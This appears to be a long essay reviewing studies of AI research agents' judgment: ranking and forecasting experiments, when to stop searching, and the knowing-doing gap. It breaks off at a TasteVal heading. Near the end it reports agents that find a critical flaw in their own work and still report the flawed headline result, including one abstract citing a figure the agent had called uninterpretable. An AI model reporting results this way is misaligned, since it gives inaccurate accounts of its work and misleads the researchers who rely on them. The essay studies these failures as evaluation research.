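Scoring by similarity makes the judge's job easier, because it only has to recognise whether two decisions are alike, not predict the result of work that nobody did. When Gong and colleagues tested the judging with GPT-5.6 Sol, reworded versions of the real decision averaged 4.00 and unrelated decisions averaged 0.10.

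The predictions scored low. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, averaged between 1.26 and 1.45, depending on how many earlier decisions it was given. Gong and colleagues also had a model write decisions that were merely related to the real one, with a different component and a different operation, and these averaged 2.39. So the predictions usually differed a good deal from what the researchers did. This is weak evidence of poor judgment, because a young project can reasonably go in many directions, and the model was given only a list of earlier decisions, without the results that the researchers would have been responding to.

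Gong and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 study 19 projects and write guidance for predicting the next decision. On 134 other projects, the guidance raised Flash-Lite's score by an average of 0.29. Guidance drawn from the finished papers alone left the average almost unchanged. Gong and colleagues conclude that the record of decisions gives a model information about scientific exploration that finished papers leave out.

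The guidance advises the model to predict a way of measuring results if the project has data but no measurements, to predict an extension of the latest decision when unsure, and to avoid committing to exact values. This is good advice for forecasting what researchers usually do, but there is much less evidence that it leads to better research. In two example conversations, guidance from ResearchTrails led GPT-5.6 Sol to suggest finding out which component was at fault before trying a remedy. That looks like an improvement, but nobody carried out either suggestion.

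### What happens when people carry out the ideas

Neither Anthropic's judge nor the similarity score tests a proposal by trying it. The best-known evidence on how much this matters concerns ideas for whole research projects. In an experiment by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, experts in language processing rated a language model's project ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, without knowing the source of each idea. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2026), by the same researchers, then tested how well such ideas worked in practice.

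Forty-three researchers each received a randomly assigned idea from either a human expert or the language model. Each spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper on the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Compared with the ratings of the original proposals, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's initial advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

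Random assignment prevented the more capable researchers from choosing the human ideas. The final scores are still opinions, but the reviewers could see the experiments' results. The most likely explanation is that the model was better at writing ideas that sounded promising than at finding ideas that worked, and that expert readers couldn't tell the difference in advance.

If the same is true of next steps, Anthropic's 64% is too high, because the researchers' steps had already been carried out and the models' proposals had not. There are reasons to expect a smaller effect. The ideas in the execution study came from a model released in 2024, and a whole project can fail in many more ways than a single step. The judge is much less likely to overestimate a proposal to read an error log than one to redesign the training data, so it would help to know how many of the 129 proposals are simple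 checks and how many are more ambitious changes.

Carrying out an agent's proposals doesn't isolate its judgment either. Anthropic also describes a project in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and the performance the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, so some of their ideas clearly worked. But they could also try a great many, and an agent with ordinary judgment can find a good idea that way if each attempt is cheap and has a clear score. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale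 models.

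## rTaste: ranking experiments when the ranking decides nothing

Kanke's study rTaste ran every experiment the agents proposed, including the ones they ranked last. This let him compare each agent's rankings with the results of all its experiments. The agents knew that every experiment would run, so their rankings were answers that didn't affect what was done.

### Five experiments, five forecasts and a ranking

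Six models each read seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026, so that an agent would find little follow-up work to repeat. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments as a single agent and five more as a team, in which separate instances drafted, criticised and revised the proposals. One model's provider refused its requests on one paper, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

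Each proposal named a hypothesis, a number to report, and a threshold the number had to pass. Four of the sets, for example, tested whether a model's own prediction errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and the fourth at 8. Once the proposals were fixed, the agent estimated the probability that each would pass and ranked the five by how worthwhile it thought they were to pursue. The instructions stated twice that all five would run with the same limits.

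A separate executor, either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, then wrote the code and ran each experiment on one GPU for at most 45 minutes, without seeing the forecasts or the ranking. As in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, using a separate executor kept a model's coding ability from affecting its score. One executor normally handled all five experiments in a set, so differences between executors are unlikely to explain why some experiments in a set did better than others. The executors produced results for 412 of the 415 experiments.

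Three models (the two executors and Grok 4.7) audited the results. They judged whether each experiment had followed its plan and produced valid evidence, rated its research value from 0 to 3, and ranked the five in each set. Kanke compared the agent's first choice with the experiment that had the best average rank. The experiments varied enough in quality for the agent to choose well or badly. The models judged 194 of the 415 to be sound, valuable and new, and only 73 of those to have also gone beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of.

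### How accurate the forecasts were

Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the experiment passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. If an agent believes that an experiment will pass with probability $p$ but reports $q$, it should expect a score of

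$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the agent can't improve its expected score by reporting a forecast other than $p$. The term $p(1-p)$ remains even when the agent is honest, and it is largest for experiments with the most uncertain outcomes.

The agents' forecasts scored 0.192 on average, where lower is better. A forecaster who gave every experiment the pass rate from the other six papers would have scored 0.240, so the agents could tell to some extent which experiments would pass. But a fresh instance of the same model, given only the paper and the proposals, did almost as well. The agents' advantage was 0.006, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. The averaged forecasts of all six models, acting as outside judges, scored 0.179, better than the agents.

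So the agents' own reading and searching did not measurably improve their forecasts. As Kanke points out, this may be partly due to the design. Each proposal had to be complete enough for a separate executor to follow, so an agent that had learned something useful from the code would probably have written it into the plan, where the outside judge could read it.

Brier scores are harder to compare between models, because each model chose its own thresholds. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the edge of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, which is harder than requiring only the measured value to pass. Their experiments therefore passed less often, and rare events are easier to forecast. The last column below corrects for this using the score each model would have got by always forecasting its own pass rate.

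| Model | Experiments that passed | Brier score | Score for always forecasting the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 |

The correction removes nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5. Astra's Brier score is 25% lower than its figure in the last column, and Claude Opus 5.5's is 20% lower. The absolute difference is slightly larger for Claude Opus 5.5, at 0.051 against 0.040. GPT-6 Luna would have scored better by giving the same number every time, although nobody could have known the best number in advance.

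Passing the threshold is also a poor measure of whether an experiment succeeded. Three models that reviewed the results found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that did not pass, and inconclusive in a fifth of those that passed. In the four experiments on prediction errors, all three reviewers thought every result supported the hypothesis, yet the one with the 8-point threshold did not pass. A good Brier score therefore shows that an agent can predict whether a result will pass the threshold the agent set. The ranking is better evidence of whether the agent can tell which experiment is worth running.

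### Whether the first choices were good

The agent's first choice was the auditors' most valued experiment in 38% of the sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. This is weak evidence of judgment, because the agent's ranking beat the simple rule of choosing whichever experiment the agent wrote first by only 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15.

In 47% of the sets, the top-ranked experiment was also the one written first, so the two methods could differ only in the other 53%. A 3-point advantage overall is about 6 points within that 53%, with an interval from roughly −15 to 28. The data therefore don't settle whether ranking the experiments is a good deal better than keeping the order they were written in, or worse.

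The agents may still have had judgment, since an agent might write its best idea first and then sensibly repeat that order when asked for a ranking. The auditors saw each set in random order and still preferred the experiment written first more often than chance would predict, so the writing order contains some information about value.

The agents' ordering also favors obvious experiments. Kanke had each model list ten follow-up experiments after reading only the paper, and 61% of the experiments written first appeared on one of those lists, compared with 35% of those written fifth. The auditors also ranked obvious experiments higher, so they and the agents may simply share a preference for the natural next step. Showing the agents their proposals in shuffled order before they ranked them would at least separate a real preference from a habit of ranking proposals in the order listed.

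The agents' first choices also passed more often than their last choices, in 47% of the sets compared with 29%. An experiment with a 47% chance of passing is more uncertain than one with a 29% chance, so the agents may have been following their instructions, which said that an experiment is useful only if its outcome isn't obvious in advance, rather than playing safe. But the 47% is an average, and could combine near-certain successes with long shots. The agents' forecasts for their first choices would show whether it does.

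The agents' first choices matched the auditors' favourite experiment more often than chance. But they were no more likely than a random pick to meet all three criteria of soundness, value and novelty, which is the more damaging result.

All these labels come from models. Kanke checked the auditors by having another model plant a known defect in copies of ten experiments. The auditors' majority vote caught eight of the defects and flagged none of the originals. The auditors agreed moderately well on research value, with a kappa between 0.56 and 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They agreed less on whether an experiment had followed its plan, with a kappa between 0.09 and 0.32. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models under test, and the agents' rankings agreed more with judges from the same provider than with others. Some of the 38% may therefore come from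 preferences that similar models share. No human researcher ranked the same experiments, so nobody knows whether 38% is low.

The auditors also ranked the experiments after seeing the results. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that outcomes are a fair measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities. The rTaste agents had no stake in the ranking and made it before seeing any results.

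### What a consequence might change

Kanke notes that an agent whose ranking decides what runs "may rank with more reasoning". Someone who favours action scores would go further and say that the agents were never really asked to choose. All five experiments would run regardless, so copying the writing order had no effect on which ones ran.

The best evidence that such rankings can still be informative comes from people. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, asked researchers who had submitted several papers to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) to rank their own papers by quality. They told the 1,342 who did so that the rankings would not affect which papers were accepted. A follow-up by Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, counted citations over the next 16 months. The researchers' highest-ranked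 papers averaged 20 citations, twice as many as their lowest-ranked ones. Among rejected papers, the averages were 12.4 and 6.4. The researchers' rankings also predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

Authors may promote their favourite papers, which would raise the citation counts, though the result held up after the researchers allowed for self-citations and early posting online. The authors were also ranking finished work they knew well, whereas the rTaste agents were ranking experiments nobody had run. So we can't infer from the ICML result how good the agents' rankings should have been, but it does refute the general claim that a ranking means nothing unless something depends on it.

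It is less clear whether the same people would have given the same rankings if acceptance had depended on them. When asked, 59.4% said they probably would, but their answers had no consequences either. ICML has since attached a small consequence to the rankings. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* (Su and Su) describes a policy under which the conference considers looking more closely at a paper's reviews if their scores disagree strongly with the author's ranking. If the 2026 rankings predict citations much better or worse than the 2023 ones, that would be some evidence of how consequences affect rankings, although the authors and papers will be different.

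Some evidence suggests that merely mentioning a consequence changes a language model's answer. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble with even odds. They then repeated the choice with a sentence saying what the tokens would determine, such as extra computing power for an AI system or money for a person. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol changed its choices. Of the 20 statistically reliable shifts, 18 were towards the guaranteed option.

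The models did not actually gain or lose any computing power or money, and Mikaelson and colleagues do not claim that the models believed the stakes were real. Choosing between gambles is also very different from choosing experiments. But the result is a reason to think that consequences could make an agent more cautious as well as making it think harder. Agents that already put the obvious experiment first might then do so more often.

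### The results of the rejected experiments

When a ranking decides which experiment runs, the evaluator sees only the chosen experiment's result. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates it with his work for a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved. D'Amour could therefore check an AI system's decision to refuse one of those applicants, but not its decision to approve someone the officers had turned down, because that person had no loan to repay.

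Observing a research agent's actions creates the same gap. If Kanke had run only the first choices, he would have seen that 47% of them passed, but not that 29% of the last choices did. He couldn't have known how often a better experiment was further down the list, and in more than half of the sets he couldn't have compared the first choice with the experiment written first. Running many continuations from the same history helps only if some of them take the other direction, because the result of an experiment that the agent always rejects stays unknown.

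Anyone with all five results can score a new ranking method on the same experiments without rerunning them. Kanke scored the outside judges this way, and could score human researchers too if they ranked the proposals before seeing the results.

Running everything also avoids a bad incentive. Suppose an agent gives one experiment a 95% chance of passing and another a 50% chance. If it forecasts honestly, its expected Brier score is 0.0475 on the first and 0.25 on the second. If only the top-ranked experiment is run and scored, the agent can expect a better score by ranking the predictable one first, even if the other would teach it far more. When both run, the ranking can't affect the forecasting score. Nobody paid or trained the rTaste agents to score well, but a developer who trained agents on scores from only their top-ranked experiments would create this incentive.

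Economists who study forecasting markets have faced this problem. *Replication Markets* (2020), a project on predicting which published findings will hold up when repeated, warns that traders may push prices so that the studies they expect to profit from are selected. The usual remedy is to give every study some chance of being run and to pay more for correct predictions about studies that were unlikely to be run.

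Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) used this remedy in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 published experiments would replicate, then repeated the 12 with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 picked at random from the remaining 17. Ten of the top 12 replicated (83%), compared with 4 of the bottom 12 (33%). If the researchers had repeated only the top 12, they couldn't have ruled out that most of the 41 would have done as well.

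A similar compromise would suit research agents when running every experiment is too expensive. The evaluator could run the agent's first choice and one of the other four, picked at random, so each set would need two runs instead of five. Over many sets, the random picks would show how good the rejected experiments were on average, but not which experiment was best in any particular set. Kanke could afford to run everything because the experiments were so small. When a single agent proposed a set of five, proposing and running it cost about $15. Full results will usually be unaffordable for choices about expensive projects, where judgment matters most.

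Even full results come from a single attempt. Each agent produced one set of proposals per paper, and Kanke reran the executor's finished code on a new machine but didn't have a second executor write it again. Another attempt might have changed which experiment came out best. The agent might also have ranked the same five differently if asked again, which would have been easy to check.

### Giving the agent a budget

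Kanke proposes a follow-up in which the agent divides a fixed research budget among its own experiments and can reallocate it after the first results. This would test whether the agent funds the experiments that turn out to be sound, valuable and not obvious.

This would give the choice a consequence, since money spent on one experiment is no longer available for another. It would also record how much better the agent thinks one experiment is than another. An agent that thinks its first choice is slightly better than its second gives the same ranking as one that thinks it is ten times better, but the two should spend their budgets very differently. Because results arrive along the way, the agent would also have to decide when to give up on an experiment it had favoured, which the rTaste agents never had to do.

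Much of the machinery for scoring an agent's judgment by its actions already exists. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for agents that try to improve AI models, every operation draws on a budget the agent can see, and training stops when the budget runs out. The agent decides how much to spend on generating data, training and evaluation. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) have shown in *PrimeScientist* that dividing a budget well improves results. Across 12 AI research tasks, their system achieved 10.3% more reward than a simpler agent that kept building on its current attempt, and it made about half as many attempts. But a fixed formula chose which plan to pursue, based on past results, a model's estimates for untried plans, and the remaining budget. The improvement is therefore at least as much evidence for the formula as for the model's judgment.

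The follow-up would bring back the selective labels problem unless the evaluator also ran the experiments that the agent didn't fund. The evaluator could run them after the agent had finished and withhold the results from it. The agent's choices would still determine what it learned and what it could do next, but the evaluator would also see how the experiments the agent passed up turned out. Experiments like those in rTaste take so few resources that the extra runs seem well worth doing.

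Kanke also suggests giving human researchers the same budget. That would supply the baseline rTaste lacks, and it would be fairer than asking people to rank a model's proposals, because each side would spend the budget on its own ideas. But the result would be harder to interpret. A researcher who got more from the budget might have chosen better among the five experiments, or might have had five better ones to choose from.

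## Agents that judge their evidence correctly and then ignore it

Knowing when to give up on an approach is part of research judgment. Zhang and colleagues measured this through both answers and actions at the same steps, using agents that look up facts rather than run experiments. Most of these agents recognised that their search tool had stopped returning anything useful but kept using it until they ran out of actions.

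### A search tool that breaks on purpose

The test uses questions from HotpotQA that need facts from two Wikipedia articles. Each question comes with its own library of ten paragraphs, two of which contain those facts. The agent can search the library, look up a keyword in the article it has open, or submit an answer. It has eight actions in all and gets no credit if it uses them up without answering. The basic instructions include neither rule.

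Zhang and colleagues make the search tool fail by swapping its results for paragraphs from other questions' libraries. The test has six versions. The tool always works in one and always fails in another. In three others it recovers after one, two or three failures, and in the last it works for two results and then fails for good. An agent does badly if it gives up at the first bad result and the tool later recovers, or if it never gives up and the tool doesn't recover.

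At each step, the researchers ask one scratch copy of the agent for a judgment, which is whether the last result was useful or useless. They ask another for a belief, which is how likely the agent is to be right if it keeps searching and if it answers now. For most of the agents, they ask these questions after the run is over, using saved histories.

### Telling the evidence from the clock

An agent that stops late in a run may be responding to bad results or to how long it has been running. When the tool fails from the start, these explanations are hard to separate because the number of failures always equals the number of results. Zhang and colleagues first planned to compare how often an agent answers after four or five failures with how often it answers after one or two. But a simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action, regardless of its results, scored +0.50 on that measure.

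They therefore compare runs at the same step. Suppose an agent has received five results. In some runs it called all five useless. In others it called the second one useful and the last three useless. An agent that weighs its evidence should be more likely to give up and answer in the first group. If it answers at this step in 40 of 100 runs in the first group and 10 of 100 in the second, its time-matched contrast is 0.40 − 0.10 = +0.30. An agent that decides when to stop only by counting steps answers equally often in both groups and scores zero. One that answers because it found something useful earlier gets a negative score.

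The full measure averages this difference over the decisions made after three to six results:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=3}^{6} w_t \left[\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all } t \text{ useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})\,\right]$$

The weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and are larger for steps with many runs of both kinds. The measure leaves out the final action, because any agent has a reason to answer there.

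### What the agents said and what they did

Zhang and colleagues tested seven agents: four that run on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a small model trained specifically to search, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Every model whose judgments they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most also recognized useful evidence, calling a paragraph with a necessary fact useful 77–98% of the time when it first appeared, although Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

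After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one of them without being forced to. When Zhang and colleagues forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

The time-matched contrast was negative for all four open models, between −0.02 and −0.11. An agent that has found something useful may be right to answer, so a negative value isn't a fault in itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that held earlier useful results constant. For the three smallest models, each further useless result lowered the chance of answering by one or two percentage points, whereas an agent weighing its evidence would have become more likely to stop.

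When the open models commented on a result unprompted in their reasoning during the run, the comment agreed with the scratch copy's judgment 87–96% of the time. This counts against the idea that the scratch copy noticed the problem only because somebody asked, as someone who favours scoring actions might object. After five such comments in a row that the results were useless, the three smallest models answered on at most 0.4% of questions and Qwen3-32B on 6%.

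It is less clear that the agents were wrong given what they believed. An agent can judge its last result useless without concluding that another search will be useless, just as a researcher can learn nothing from one experiment and sensibly run another. How long to persist depends on how often tools recover, which nobody told the agents. In the main test, a tool that has failed five times in a row never recovers, so stopping then is right. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the tool recovered after exactly five failures. In that version, a rule of stopping after five failures cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41% to 20%.

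### Why they might have kept searching

The belief question deals with this problem because it concerns the same choice as the action. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it continued, so a mistaken belief could explain some of its searching. That explanation fits Llama-3.1-8B less well, because its own estimates favoured answering immediately at 595 decision points and it answered at only 32 of them. Qwen2.5-7B answered at 267 of 2,443 such points. These two results are the study's best evidence that an agent's answers can fail to guide its actions. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the Claude models for these estimates, so the study can't rule out that Claude Haiku 4.5 expected the tool to recover.

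Telling the agents they could answer from memory, in case they had thought this wasn't allowed, made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but too readily. When the tool was set to recover after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

Or the models may not have known that their actions were limited. When the instructions stated the budget and showed a countdown, the three smallest models did answer, but mostly on the last possible action. Doubling the budget to 16 actions moved their typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth.

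Zhang and colleagues also put the stopping rule in the instructions, telling the agents to stop searching and answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it in part, with contrasts of +0.09 and +0.08, but the other two open models did not. The three smallest models still had contrasts between −0.14 and −0.24 when shown a running total of useless results at every step, so they had not simply lost count.

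A model that ignores its evidence when the alternative is to answer from memory can still act on it when there is another tool to try. When the agents could also use a slower backup search that always worked, both Qwen3 models usually switched to it after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched by its fourth action on only 17% of questions. It answered 5% of questions correctly when the main tool failed throughout, compared with 50% when the main tool worked.

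### Stopping the agent from outside

Zhang and colleagues then took the decision away from the agent with an enforced rule. The harness (the software that passes the agent's commands to its tools) counts the useless judgments and, after five in a row, blocks every action except submitting an answer.

Success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for all four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, which gained the most, from 50.1% to 59.8%. The contrast also rose, to between +0.33 and +0.40, but necessarily so because the rule forces the agent to stop on its own judgments. The increase in success is the more important finding because it shows that the agents already had information that would have improved their results if they had acted on it.

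A crude program that labeled a result useless when it shared few words with the question did about as well as the agents' own judgments, so the improvement doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. The failed results in this test were paragraphs about unrelated subjects, which are easy to spot. In a harder version, they were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. The open models still labeled 84–97% of them useless, and after five in a row they gave an answer on 2–23% of questions.

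Zhang and colleagues devised the time-matched contrast after seeing some results, so they wrote down 19 predictions and then repeated the main comparisons on 300 new questions. All 19 held. The open models' contrasts were between −0.03 and −0.09 when they ran unaided and between +0.30 and +0.35 under the enforced rule. The result is therefore solid for these models on questions of this kind.

### The same success for different reasons

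Scoring only the judgments would give these agents nearly full marks for recognising a failed source, although that skill had little effect on when they stopped. The comparison between stating the budget and enforcing the rule shows that scoring only success would also be a mistake, but a different one.

| Model | Success, budget stated | Success, rule enforced | Contrast, budget stated | Contrast, rule enforced |
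|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% | 32.8% | −0.10 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.4% | 47.4% | −0.20 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.1% | 57.2% | 0.00 | +0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.8% | 23.7% | −0.18 | +0.33 |

For the first three models, the difference in success between stating the budget and enforcing the rule is too small to tell from chance. But the agent stops for different reasons: with the budget stated, because the deadline is near or enough time has passed, and under the enforced rule, because its results have been useless. Qwen2.5-7B does better with the budget stated, because its main fault is answering too early, which the enforced rule can't prevent.

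Changing the budget shows why the agent stops. When the budget was doubled, Qwen3-8B increased its searches and lookups on a tool that never worked from 5.8 to 12.0, while its success rate there went from 20% to 18%. Under the enforced rule, searches and lookups rose only from 5.1 to 5.5. A few wasted searches use very little compute, but a research agent with the same habit would use up its whole computing budget on an approach that wasn't working.

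Claude Haiku 4.5 is an even clearer case. When the instructions put a price on each search, it got 66.3% of answers right, compared with 61.1% on the same questions under the enforced rule. Some of that lead probably comes from a fix to its output format that the earlier runs lacked. But its decisions to stop searching hardly depended on the evidence. For someone who only wants correct answers under a fixed price and deadline, this is the better agent, whatever its reason for stopping. That reason does matter for predicting what it will do with a different budget or a less reliable tool.

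### How much of this applies to stronger models

Looking up facts in ten paragraphs is far simpler than research, and most of the tests used small models. Larger models did somewhat better. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence unaided. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer when the tool had failed from the start than when it had begun failing at the third result. It still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. The rule raised Sonnet's success on a tool that never worked from 40% to 51%, but the overall gain of 2.2 points could be chance with only 100 questions.

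More reasoning doesn't reliably help. When the tool never worked, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11% with it off. But with reasoning on, it also answered before seeing any real result on 47% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures.

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found a more encouraging effect of reasoning on a simpler decision, whether to call a tool at all. On tasks that always needed a tool, it took the share of cases in which a model judged correctly but failed to act, and subtracted the share in which the model acted correctly despite a wrong judgment. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for one version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 for its reasoning version. The smaller figure means that failures to act on a correct judgment no longer far outnumbered the opposite mismatch,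 though both could still have been common. Deciding that a task needs a tool is also one step from using it, whereas deciding to abandon a tool requires combining several results.

### The knowing-doing gap

Researchers call this kind of mismatch the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) traces the term, as applied to language models, to two 2024 papers, one by Paglieri and colleagues and the other by Ruoss and colleagues. Both are about models that could describe what to do in simple games but couldn't do it.

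Schmied and colleagues measured the gap between reasoning and action in small Gemma 2 models, using a set of buttons that gave different average rewards. To find the best button, a model has to try the ones it knows little about. The models' reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still pressed the button that had given the best rewards so far. Further training on the rewards narrowed the gap.

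Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, looked for it in stronger models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. Each model managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, during which hidden problems arose, such as a blocked port or a failing supplier. It had to explain every order in writing, and another model checked which problems the explanation named. Deb and Krishnan scored the costs as

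$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{reference}}}$$

$C_{\text{simple}}$ is the cost of a fixed ordering rule that ignores all signs of trouble, and $C_{\text{reference}}$ is the cost of a statistical program that sees the same weekly reports as the agent. An agent with a skill of 0 does as well as the simple rule, and one with a skill of 1 does as well as the program.

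Each of the four models identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Their skill scores ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 to −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 spotted problems slightly sooner than the other two, but on average they did worse than a rule that didn't detect problems at all. Their recorded explanations suggest they overreacted. After correctly identifying a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ordered 80 units on top of 117 already on the way, when customers were buying about 20 a week.

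These results show that a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good decision, but it's not obvious that the models identified the right action and failed to take it. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that a port was congested. Six weeks later, with no stock left, it ordered nothing because it had 104 units in transit, though those units were stuck behind the same congestion. Its action followed from its written reasoning, which was mistaken. The reference program also had information about how long each kind of problem tends to last, while the models had only a general description.

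### The step between a correct reading and a correct conclusion

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) shows where such reasoning goes wrong in a task much closer to research. Agents experimented on simulated networks of 20 invented genes, each network with a hidden fault, and had to name the fault and then find a change that restored normal behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 networks of medium difficulty but identified only 55% of the faults. An evaluator who scored only the repairs would have overestimated how often it understood the fault.

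When an experiment could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. One agent tested the fault it most suspected in three ways, and all three results counted against it, but 14 experiments later the agent still named that fault. These agents also seem to have ignored the evidence. To test this, Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models the same evidence with varying amounts of help.

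| What the model received | Correct answers across the models |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults and what each predicts | 97–100% |
| A full experimental record, two possible faults and what each predicts | 88–100% |
| A full record and two possible faults, without the predictions | 51–74% |
| A full record only | 37–77% |
| Its own live session with the same networks | 9–58% |

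Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to work out what each fault would predict. Guessing between the two faults would score about 50% in the third row, so some of the models did little better than chance. The models could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it, but only if somebody else had worked out the predictions. The other rows show that the agents often hadn't worked out what their evidence meant, but an evaluator who asked only the question in the first row would conclude that they had understood it and then ignored it.

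*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by asking agents factual questions at the same point as each decision. Among strong systems, most errors came when the agent had the facts right and still chose badly. Some agents failed to combine the facts, some followed irrelevant cues, and some chose the wrong next goal. The knowing-doing gap is therefore better understood as describing a mismatch than as explaining it. To explain a particular case, the evaluator has to ask about the decision, as Zhang and colleagues did with their belief question, and not just about the facts behind it.

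### Research agents that find the flaw and report the result anyway

The closest parallel in research is an agent that finds a serious problem in its own work and doesn't act on it. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 tasks drawn from published science. Each agent planned a study, carried it out, wrote a report and reviewed it. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a critical flaw during its review but left the conclusion unchanged.

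One agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs with a neural network, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything, and the agent wrote in its own review that the "headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". It then opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure anyway. Retraining the network or adding a basic comparison would have taken very little work.

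The 82.5% figure is less certain than the example. A model counted the failures by reading each run's files. Overall, it agreed well with human experts on 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues don't report the agreement for this failure, and they are less confident about the group of failures that includes it. The agents also had fixed limits on time and text, so some may have found the flaw too late to fix it.

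People who have read such runs describe the same behaviour. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 64 attempts at open research problems, in which agents noticed that they hadn't met a requirement and recorded the shortfall instead of fixing it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) follows two long projects in which the agents consistently reviewed their own work negatively. Both agents reran experiments and added checks, but neither abandoned its approach and started again. However, they had to produce a paper and had no option to say that the project had failed. Recording a limitation can also be right when there is no time to remove it, but the agent in the forecasting study failed because it kept the claim it had just rejected.

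Another case from Fei and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell from a run alone whether an agent ignored its own judgment. The agent was scored on its average over six problems. One of them, about fluid flow, scored −12.1 and pulled the average down. The agent called it the dominant problem, made one unsuccessful attempt at it, and spent the rest of its effort raising a problem it had already won from 0.38 to 0.79. That added 0.07 to its average, while bringing the fluid-flow score up to zero would have added 2.0.

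Fei and colleagues describe this as a correct diagnosis followed by misplaced effort. But the agent had also written that the fluid-flow problem was "data-limited". If it believed that more work couldn't help, moving on was consistent with its judgment, though that belief may not have been reasonable. Asking a scratch copy of the agent, just before the agent moved on, how likely another attempt was to succeed would have helped to show whether the agent misjudged the odds or judged them well and ignored them.

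## TasteVal: scoring actions while another model writes the code

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn score a model's actions but leave the coding to a second model. The tested model's choices still count as actions, because every experiment uses part of a limited budget and the final score depends on what the experiments produce.

### The Researcher and the Coder

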